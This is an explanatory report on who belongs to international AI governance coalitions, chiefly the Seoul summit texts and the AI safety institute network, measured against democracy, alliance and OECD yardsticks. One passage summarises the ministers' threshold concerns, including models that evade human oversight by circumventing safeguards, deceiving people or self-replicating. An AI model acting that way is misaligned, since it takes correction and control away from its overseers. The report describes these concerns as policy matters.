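# Who belongs to international AI governance coalitions, and whether they are limited to Western-allied democracies

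## How states join AI agreements, and what "Western-allied democracy" can mean

International AI governance coalitions are groups of states that have adopted a declaration or treaty on artificial intelligence, or formed a network or organisation to work on it. Governments have been forming them since 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich economies, adopted its AI principles. Some coalitions have about a dozen members, while others include every UN member state. Most of their documents have no legal force.

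Critics say the most substantive coalitions consist mainly of the United States, its allies and other democracies. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of the AI body that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe the established Western-led bodies as clubs for states with shared values. Most of these researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they publish their coding so that others can contest it. Natorski (2025) makes a milder criticism in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finding that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant work.

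The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 shows why people disagree about whether AI governance coalitions are limited to Western-allied democracies. On 21 May, the leaders of ten states and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. On 22 May, ministers from 27 states and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including ministers from Kenya, Indonesia, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reprints both texts with their party lists. People can accurately cite the summit as evidence of either a narrow or a broad coalition, depending on which text they use.

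A single outsider on a membership list refutes the claim that *only* Western-allied democracies belong, but it is weak evidence against the claim that the members are *mainly* these democracies.

### From invitation to signature

Most AI coalitions start when a government decides to hold a summit, chooses whom to invite and circulates a draft. For the 2023 summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the Dutch government prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit began, according to a diplomat interviewed by Natorski. South Korea drafted the document for the 2024 REAIM summit after consulting governments region by region. Companies, academics and campaigners attend these events in large numbers (The Hague drew more than 2,000 delegates), but governments settle the wording among themselves. A state that is invited late probably receives a nearly final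 text, so its main choice is whether to endorse it.

Around 80 countries sent delegations to the REAIM meetings, but attending did not commit any of them to endorse the outcome. States can also endorse an agreement long after the meeting, so any count of signatories needs a date. The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023 with 47 endorsing states, and by the end of 2024 the declaration had 58.

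A government that "signs" a non-binding document usually just agrees to be named in the text. No parliament votes on it and no court can enforce it. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is typical, ministers "recognize", "encourage" and "affirm", and the closest they come to a promise is that they "plan to share best practices". The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies took the same approach in the Hiroshima code, their 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which leaves each jurisdiction to apply it in its own way.

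Joining a treaty, by contrast, takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to declare that it means to join. It then ratifies the treaty, which makes the obligations binding on the state and in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Treaty registers record the two acts separately, along with any later withdrawal. The register for the Organization of American States' *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance (Rio Treaty)*, a 1947 defence pact, lists Ecuador's withdrawal in 2014. The main example among AI agreements is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and a count of its members has to specify whether it uses signatures or ratifications.

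A government risks little by signing a non-binding declaration, so its signature is weak evidence that it will change anything at home. A refusal is more informative, because a government that turns down a text with no legal force must object to its wording, its sponsors or the other signatories.

Joining a standing organisation takes longer. Under the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), a country may ask to join or the existing members may approach it. The members, sitting as the OECD Council, decide whether to open talks, adopt a roadmap of reviews and reforms, and then decide whether to invite the candidate. They normally act by consensus, so one member can block a candidate. Adhering to a single OECD text is far easier. Natorski notes that the OECD's AI principles had 47 adherents by 2024, including nine non-members such as Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine.

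### What a missing name can mean

A state may be missing from a list for four quite different reasons, and the list alone will not show which one applies.

A state may be missing from an agreement because the host never invited it or because the members refused to admit it. Critics object mainly to this kind of exclusion, which is hard to prove for summits because hosts do not always publish their invitation lists. It is easier to document in organisations with formal entry procedures, such as the OECD, which put its accession talks with Russia on hold in 2014.

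A state may also be absent because it did not take up a place it had. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago in 2023 and agreed to set up a working group on AI. Representatives of 17 states carry on that work. Natorski points out that Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries are missing from the group although they took part in Santiago, and nobody barred them. A small foreign ministry may lack the staff to follow another process, and a larger one may have lost interest.

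A state can also attend a summit without endorsing its final statement. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two governments most often accused of controlling these coalitions, did this in Paris in February 2025, when more than 60 countries backed the statement.

Finally, a state may take part through the European Union. The Seoul Declaration lists the EU alongside France, Germany and Italy, leaving 24 of the 27 EU members unlisted. The Ministerial Statement adds the Netherlands and Spain, leaving 22 unlisted. It would be odd to call Denmark or Ireland a non-signatory in the same sense as Russia, but neither text includes a statement that the EU represents its unlisted members, so their representation is only a reasonable inference. Europe's share of the membership will also differ depending on whether one counts states or parties.

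Some coalitions have no usable membership list. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in workshops on China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but Natorski found no official list of them. The UN General Assembly adopted both its US-sponsored and its Chinese-sponsored AI resolutions without a vote, so every member state backs both, and only the co-sponsor lists show which states were keen.

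### Who may enter

Guey and colleagues sort international AI bodies and texts by the "gate" at the entrance, and they define four types:

- Values-gated: members must share political commitments. The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the EU launched in 2020, ties its work to human rights and the democratic values its members share.
- Capability-gated: entry depends on a state's weight or capacity. The example is the OECD's AI principles.
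- Regional: geography decides. The African Union's AI strategy is for African Union members.
- Universal-open: any sovereign state may take part, as with the recommendation on AI ethics that the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted in 2021.

The scheme is useful but rough. Guey and colleagues don't define "capability-gated", so the definition above is the natural reading of the term. Their table also contains a fifth label, "club", which they apply to the Seoul Declaration, the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, and a statement by BRICS, the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A club in this sense restricts who is invited without stating a rule. That describes summits well. No charter states the entry condition for the Seoul documents, so readers have to infer it from who attended.

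The OECD, which wrote the most widely copied AI principles, is the doubtful case. The criteria in its 2017 framework include being a "significant player", which is a test of capability. But they also include "like-mindedness", and the framework repeats the members' description of themselves as "committed to the values of democracy". By any ordinary meaning of the words, that is a values test.

Natorski classifies the same material differently, putting the OECD principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention under "open membership" because states outside those organisations can adhere to the results. Both descriptions are partly right, because a small group with shared values writes the text and a much larger group may then sign up to it. Whether one calls that open or closed depends on whether one judges by who writes the rules or by who can accept them, and the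 critics plainly judge by who writes them.

### Three yardsticks for a "Western-allied democracy"

A Western-allied democracy is a democracy that is also an ally or close partner of the United States. No single published list covers both criteria, so this report uses three: countries rated "Free" by Freedom House, countries with a defence treaty with the United States, and members of the OECD.

The rating comes from *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey by Freedom House, a US non-profit. Its analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. The label also depends on the balance between the two parts. In Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, Colombia and Albania both have 69 points, but Colombia is rated Free and Albania Partly Free. "Free" is a fairly demanding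 standard. Democracy Without Borders (2026) gives the totals as 89 Free, 52 Partly Free and 67 Not Free, while Freedom House counts 106 countries as electoral democracies, so at least 17 electoral democracies are not rated Free. India, with 62 points, is only Partly Free, and many people would object to a test of democracy that excludes it.

The rating does not measure geopolitical alignment. South Africa scores 81, the same as the United States, but belongs to BRICS. Ratings also change from year to year, so a state's 2026 score may differ from its score when it signed an agreement in 2024.

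A defence treaty is a more direct measure of alignment. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) counts a state as a security ally only if a written agreement clearly obliges the United States to defend it. Arms sales, access to bases and promises to consult do not qualify. *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?* (Armbruster and Friedman, 2022) counted 51 such countries before Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The countries outside NATO are on the list because of US pacts with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, and the Rio Treaty, which covers much of Latin America.

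This treaty test is both too broad and too narrow. It counts Brazil as an ally under the Rio Treaty, which Armbruster and Friedman call arguably "moribund". That alliance looks thin in the 2025 expert survey that Preble, Grieco and Ashford report in *Fit for Purpose?*. Latin American respondents thought that every American reassurance measure except joint exercises left their countries less secure. The test also leaves out Switzerland, Ireland and Austria, as well as Israel, which Armbruster and Friedman class as a "quasi-ally" along with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine. In *Legacy or Liability?*, Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) exclude India and Taiwan from their audit of US alliances on the same ground, though they call both important partners.

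OECD membership is the closest single measure of both "Western-allied" and "democracy", since the 38 members are mostly rich, mostly democratic and mostly close to the United States. But Hungary and Mexico are members, and Freedom House rates both Partly Free. *OECD membership and the values of the organisation*, a paper by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), found that several countries, including current members, would do poorly on a stricter test of values. Membership also lags behind political alignment. The OECD opened membership talks with Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania only in 2022, when all three were already in the EU and NATO. Using OECD membership to judge whether the OECD's own AI principles are limited to Western-allied democracies would be circular.

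Seven states show how far the three can diverge.

| State | Freedom House rating, 2026 | US treaty ally | OECD member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 96, Free | No | Yes |
| Israel | 73, Free | No | Yes |
| Brazil | 73, Free | On paper (Rio Treaty) | No, in accession talks |
| India | 62, Partly Free | No | No, "Key Partner" |
| Philippines | 58, Partly Free | Yes | No |
| Singapore | 48, Partly Free | No | No |
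| Türkiye | 32, Not Free | Yes (NATO) | Yes |

Türkiye is a Western ally but not a democracy in Freedom House's sense. It joined NATO in 1952 and belongs to the OECD, so it passes two of the three tests. But Freedom House has rated it Not Free since 2018, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey earns worst due process score globally after sharp decline in freedoms* (2026). It therefore already had that rating when its minister joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

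Singapore is harder to classify. It fails all three tests, yet it was one of the ten states behind the Seoul Declaration. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) gives the country one point out of four on whether its head of government came to power through free and fair elections. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Singapore Relations* (2025) states that Singapore is not a treaty ally. It also describes a naval base that can take American aircraft carriers, US warships and patrol aircraft operating from the island, Singapore's orders for F-35 fighters, and a security partnership that many observers rank among the strongest in the region. Singapore also has a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia. Its largest trading partner is China, and its leaders warn Washington against trying to contain Beijing.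 Singapore is therefore a close partner in practice, but on Freedom House's scores it falls well short of a free democracy.

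## The Seoul Declaration and the network of AI safety institutes

Singapore joined the Seoul Declaration because the hosts invited it to the online leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the United Kingdom chaired the session on 21 May 2024, the summit's first day. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) that Wong would attend at the two chairs' invitation. The session lasted less than two hours. According to the official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a limited number of participants would report on how they were keeping the commitments they had made at the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

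*Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the participants as Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US, the United Nations, the OECD and several AI developers. Kishida took part by video message. Australia did not take part in the session but joined the outcome document.

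Eleven parties adopted the Declaration. Seven are the G7 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy), and an eighth is the EU, which also attends G7 meetings. The other three are Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2024) also described the text as a declaration from the G7, the EU and these three countries.

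China had no opportunity to accept or refuse this text. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day. (CSIS adds that the leaders' session convened the same governments as Bletchley. That can only refer to Bletchley's own leaders' session, since 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration.)

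### What the Declaration contains on membership

None of the Declaration's nine paragraphs sets a condition for signing or gives another government a way to endorse the text later.

In paragraph 5 of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The same sentence lists other aims, including privacy, narrower digital divides and progress on the UN's development goals. As worded, democratic values are a purpose of the cooperation rather than a condition for joining it. In practice, the phrase could still be an implied test, because a government that rejects liberal democracy as a standard would find it awkward to sign.

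The evidence on how strict that test was is mixed. Singapore signed despite its low Freedom House scores. But the next day's Seoul Ministerial Statement, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined, does not mention democratic values or the rule of law. The text that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints still includes human rights. The drafters may have softened the language for a wider group, or separate teams may have written the two documents.

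In paragraph 7, by contrast, the leaders recognise that AI will affect all states and promise to include "a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gave this promise prominence, but it is modest, since it offers a part in conversations rather than a share in drafting or deciding. "Stakeholders" need not mean governments either, since the sentence before it also refers to companies, academics and civil society. Computer Weekly recalls that more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions had called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity" amid concern that it excluded workers and others whom AI affects directly. A host could include these groups without inviting more states.

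In paragraph 3 of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders say they will keep supporting the G7's Hiroshima code, so an outside government that joined would be endorsing a code it had no part in writing. The leaders also welcome a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and in paragraph 8 they promise to engage with the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. The UN is open to every state and the G20 includes China and Russia, but the other four are the Western-led bodies at the centre of the dispute over membership.

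### The Statement of Intent on safety science

The Declaration's most practical result came from its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The statement concerns AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea had announced plans by the end of the Seoul summit.

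The annex has the same eleven parties. In the text that Japan's foreign ministry published as *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), they say they intend to draw on shared scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, and to make their technical methods compatible. They then list steps that this "may include":

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
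- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) or writing them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting research security, which usually means keeping sensitive work away from thieves and hostile governments.

The parties would share information about models only "as appropriate" and exchange or jointly write evaluations only "where appropriate". The statement covers only commercially and publicly available AI systems, which appears to leave out military ones. It does not oblige any party to found an institute, spend money or share test results. The parties "commend" the work of creating institutes, and in the Declaration they "support" efforts already under way.

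The statement ends with an ambition to build an international network "among key partners". The parties did not define "key partners", so the later choice of members was a political decision that the text barely constrained.

### Who got into the network

US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the Seoul summit. It first met six months later, and its expected membership changed in the meantime. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the Statement of Intent. In September, however, Raimondo and secretary of state Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

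The members formally launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the date on its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list matches the Declaration's, except that it includes Kenya and omits Germany and Italy.

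In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and thought the network was better understood as a group of separate bodies than as a single organization. CSIS thought the network worked by consensus, or by letting members opt in, only because nobody had chosen another method.

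Countries evidently did not need an institute to join. The mission statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, and CSIS noted that autumn that neither Kenya nor Australia had made clear whether it would set one up. But real participation is expensive. CSIS put the typical member's budget at about $10 million a year and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people, while the British institute had about £50 million. Many governments could not spare those resources for a single technical field.

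Both groups of researchers wanted the network to grow but worried about how growth would affect it. CSIS recommended admitting more countries, especially developing ones, because they might spot risks that the existing members had missed. It also suggested that applicants, even those that share the members' values, should first show they had enough expertise to contribute. Adan and colleagues preferred tiered membership. Core members with established institutes would vote, associate members with newer efforts would join working groups, and companies, academics and other governments could observe.

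Tiers might not remove the politics. Adan and colleagues thought that the methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Alliances would then affect which institutes share these methods within the network, as well as which institutes can join it.

#### Kenya, Germany and Italy

Kenya did not join the Declaration because it was not at the leaders' session. It could still join the network because membership was never limited to the Declaration's signatories. Kenya's minister was in Seoul the next day and joined the Ministerial Statement, whose signatories planned to cooperate through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". But sixteen other states outside the Declaration, including India and Israel, also joined the Statement, so this does not explain why Kenya was chosen for the network.

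The American organisers most likely invited Kenya because they wanted a developing country in the network. In the part of the mission statement quoted in a 2024 fact sheet on the launch by NIST, the US standards agency, the members stress cultural and linguistic diversity and promise benefits to countries "at all stages of development". Without Kenya, the network would have had nine rich members and no African one, and those words would have been unconvincing. Kenya's membership shows that the network is not closed in principle to states other than rich allies, but this is only one member, and it joined at the invitation of the United States.

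Germany and Italy both adopted the Declaration and its annex, yet Adan and colleagues found that they take part in the network only through the EU. France is represented both in its own right and through the EU. Political alignment can't explain why Germany and Italy are not members in their own right, since both are NATO members and G7 democracies. A lack of institutes is a more plausible reason, although Kenya and Australia joined without one.

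Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, and the government announced its establishment in Berlin on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) treats the decision as carrying out what Germany endorsed in Seoul more than two years before. For now the institute is virtual. The federal cybersecurity office handles attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency handles unintended failures. The institute has no regulatory powers.

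Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany intends the institute to join the international network. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, a German news agency report, quotes the official aim of working with "European and transatlantic partners". Pralle and colleagues point out that until the institute has built up its own capacity, Germany depends heavily on what partner institutes abroad choose to share. Such dependence would presumably be a much bigger problem for a state that, unlike Germany, has neither an EU seat nor close allies.

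### What the network has done

The members ran their first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model invents information that is not in the material it was given. NIST reported that small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model, could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore get different results for the same model, which is a good practical reason to use common methods.

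At the same meeting, the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They also announced more than $11 million from the US, Australia, South Korea and private funders for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and fraudulent voices. The total appears to count only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through the US aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled by mid-2025.

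That change of administration also altered the direction of the network, which the United States had been the first to chair. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already renamed its own the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain would be Network Coordinator. American dislike of the word "safety" was probably also a factor.

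The United States remained in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST (2026) described the preliminary consensus reached there as reflecting much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated testing. It added that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. NIST was unusually frank about the advantage of founding membership, which lets members shape the methods before anyone else sees them.

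The network was still active in mid-2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul alongside a major machine-learning conference and completed its first best-practice guide. The guide, which is for independent evaluators, covers how to choose tests that fit the question, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug the work. Members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of bare models, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short. The next guidance will focus on AI agents.

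The network's membership has not changed. In 2024 NIST called the ten founders "initial members", which Adan and colleagues took as a hint that more would join. UK AISI's list from July 2026 has the same ten members.

### China's counterpart

China had no official AI safety institute when the network first met, although several government-linked institutions were doing similar work, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* noted that week. The lack of an institute is a weak reason for China's absence, because the members had admitted two countries without one. Writing just before the meeting, Adan and colleagues gave a more political reason, that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. They proposed bringing in individual Chinese scientists, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers.

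China responded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reports that an official list of the summit's side events called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry.

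CnAISDA is very different from the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job is to represent China abroad and that its claim to government backing is credible, but they could not establish which part of the government backs it. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body and suggests that Beijing may not have settled on an approach.

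These doubts make CnAISDA an awkward partner for joint testing, but it could still plausibly join the network, which has no entry rule and admits any government-mandated office. Its subject matter is no obstacle either. In a document it shared in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint, CnAISDA calls for shared red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic risks. These proposals are closer to the British institute's original purpose than much of what newer institutes do. Unlike the Seoul texts, the document puts the UN in charge as the central platform, with safety institutes around the world supporting it.

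The harder obstacles are on the American side. Singer and colleagues cite fears in Washington that technical cooperation would improve China's military capabilities, as well as proposed laws to restrict joint research. The US government has also put the Beijing Academy, one of CnAISDA's founders, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Other network members have been more willing to engage. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

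CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion on testing and standards in Shanghai on the evening of 18 July 2026, during China's annual World AI Conference. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, a co-host, reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that more than 70 people came. They included conference delegates from four members of the network (Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea) and two non-members (India and the Netherlands). The organisers named countries and embassy officials but no foreign safety institutes, so the event is evidence of informal contact but not of a link between CnAISDA and the network.

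## The Seoul Ministerial Statement and China's missing signature

The hosts of the AI Seoul Summit invited China to the ministers' session on 22 May 2024, the day after the leaders met without it. Ministers from 27 states and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement at the session. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names all the parties. By region they are:

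- Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine, plus the EU
- Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand
- the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico and Chile
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

### What the ministers promised

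The ministers' most important promise concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could take a model past those thresholds. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

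The Seoul Ministerial Statement names two kinds of dangerous capability. The first is giving non-state actors meaningful help in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't cover governments' own weapons programmes. The second is evading human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by a model copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

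The thresholds depend on what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations". On a natural reading, a model that can guide an untrained group through making a nerve agent has reached the threshold even if its public version refuses such requests. The remaining question is whether the refusals withstand attempts to defeat them. The ministers list robustness against attack as a possible criterion, along with foreseeable misuse, the deployment setting, and how many people the model reaches. They give no numbers, tests, or procedure for deciding that a model has reached a threshold.

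News coverage and official publicity made the ministers' promise sound firmer than it was. The UK government announced in a press release the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline described them as setting "red lines", although its article noted that the statement lacked specificity. The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals". They did not say that every government must accept the same threshold, or that anyone must stop a model that exceeds it. The joint statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds.

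The day before, sixteen AI developers had gone further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would decide when not to release a model, and countries would work out where risks become severe.

The ministers also recognised their domestic role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of commercially or publicly available frontier models, and in promoting credible external evaluations (tests by people outside the developer) of models that could pose severe risks. This matters most to governments with frontier developers on their territory. Few of the 27 signatories had any, so most gave up little by signing.

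The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity. The ministers supported better access to AI resources for small firms and universities, AI education, and joint research with developing countries. They also encouraged low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres, in which the host, South Korea, had an industrial interest. Its science ministry said the statement included the country's own vision for low-power chips, according to *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a Yonhap report carried by the Philippine News Agency. These provisions come with no money or deadlines, but they probably made the statement more attractive to governments with no frontier models to regulate.

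### What changed after Bletchley

Twenty-eight states and the EU had signed the AI Safety Summit's Bletchley Declaration (2023) in Britain six months earlier. Twenty-five of those states and the EU also signed the Seoul statement. The other three, Brazil, China and Ireland, signed only at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new in Seoul. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, leaving Mexico as the only ministerial signatory not on the updated Bletchley list.

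The Bletchley signatories and the parties to the Ministerial Statement differ by five names, but these changes are easy to miss because both groups have been counted as 28. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists the same 28 participants for both summits, and its Bletchley count includes the EU but leaves out Britain, the host. The Ministerial Statement also has 28 parties if the EU counts as one, and The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* accordingly reported that "28 countries" had adopted it.

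The texts differ too. At Bletchley, governments agreed to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and to build their own risk-based policies, recognising that their approaches and classifications of risk might differ with national circumstances and laws. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) explains that they did not identify the risks in detail because discussions were at an early stage and countries had different perspectives.

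In Seoul the ministers still acknowledged "different domestic capacities" and referred to applicable domestic frameworks. But to set thresholds jointly, governments would eventually have to agree on which models are dangerous. That is a larger commitment than the Bletchley text involved, though neither document is binding.

### The three lists against the three yardsticks

The claim that AI coalitions include only Western-allied democracies can now be checked against three lists. The counts below use US defence treaties, OECD membership and Freedom House's 2024 ratings, which cover events in 2023. They exclude the EU, which is not a state, and count the United States as meeting the treaty criterion.

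| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 28 | 10 | 27 |
| Free | 16 | 9 | 15 |
| Partly Free | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Not Free | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| United States and its treaty allies | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| OECD members | 16 | 9 | 17 |
| Pass all three tests | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Pass none | 10 | 1 | 9 |

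Nine of the ten states on the leaders' list pass all three tests, and Singapore passes none. The group therefore consists mainly, but not only, of Western-allied democracies.

Freedom House rated 12 of the 27 states on the ministerial list below Free, so the list is clearly not limited to Western-allied democracies. Whether it consists mainly of them is less clear. Each of the three tests taken alone gives a small majority (15, 15 and 17 states), but only 13 states, slightly under half, pass all three. The treaty count of 15 is also generous, because it includes Chile, whose only US defence pact is the Rio Treaty, and New Zealand, to which the United States suspended its defence obligations in 1986. Without them, the treaty count falls to 13.

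Seventeen states on the Bletchley or Seoul lists fail at least one test:

| State | Freedom House rating, 2024 | US treaty ally | OECD member | Documents joined by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Free | On paper (Rio Treaty) | No | Bletchley |
| China | Not Free | No | No | Bletchley |
| India | Partly Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Indonesia | Partly Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
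| Ireland | Free | No | Yes | Bletchley |
| Israel | Free | No | Yes | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Kenya | Partly Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Mexico | Partly Free | No (left the Rio Treaty in 2004) | Yes | Ministerial |
| Nigeria | Partly Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Philippines | Partly Free | Yes | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Rwanda | Not Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
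| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Singapore | Partly Free | No | No | All three |
| Switzerland | Free | No | Yes | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Türkiye | Not Free | Yes (NATO) | Yes | Bletchley, ministerial |
| Ukraine | Partly Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | No | No | Bletchley, ministerial |

The claim fails for the ministerial list even under looser definitions. If every Partly Free country counts as a democracy, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria qualify, but Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE still do not. If "ally" includes informal partners such as Saudi Arabia, the UAE, India and Singapore, Rwanda is still excluded, and it would be hard to include Indonesia or Nigeria, which both keep their distance from alliances.

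Critics could, however, point out that the ministers' group ended up without any government that Washington treats as an adversary, although it was open to governments that are not democracies. China was the only major rival of the United States on the Bletchley list, and no such rival is among the 27 ministerial signatories. Russia signed none of the three documents. Whether this counts against the hosts depends on why China did not sign, since they had invited it.

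### Signatures and seats

Signing the statement did not necessarily mean being a main participant in the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists 19 governments as the main participants. All of them except China adopted the statement.

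Nine signatories are not on the Japanese list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. That list covers "main" participants and may be incomplete, but Yonhap also reported that 19 countries attended, along with the United Nations and the European Commission, and The Asia Business Daily reported the same total of 21 delegations. Several governments therefore seem to have endorsed the text without sending a minister, and Kenya may be one of them.

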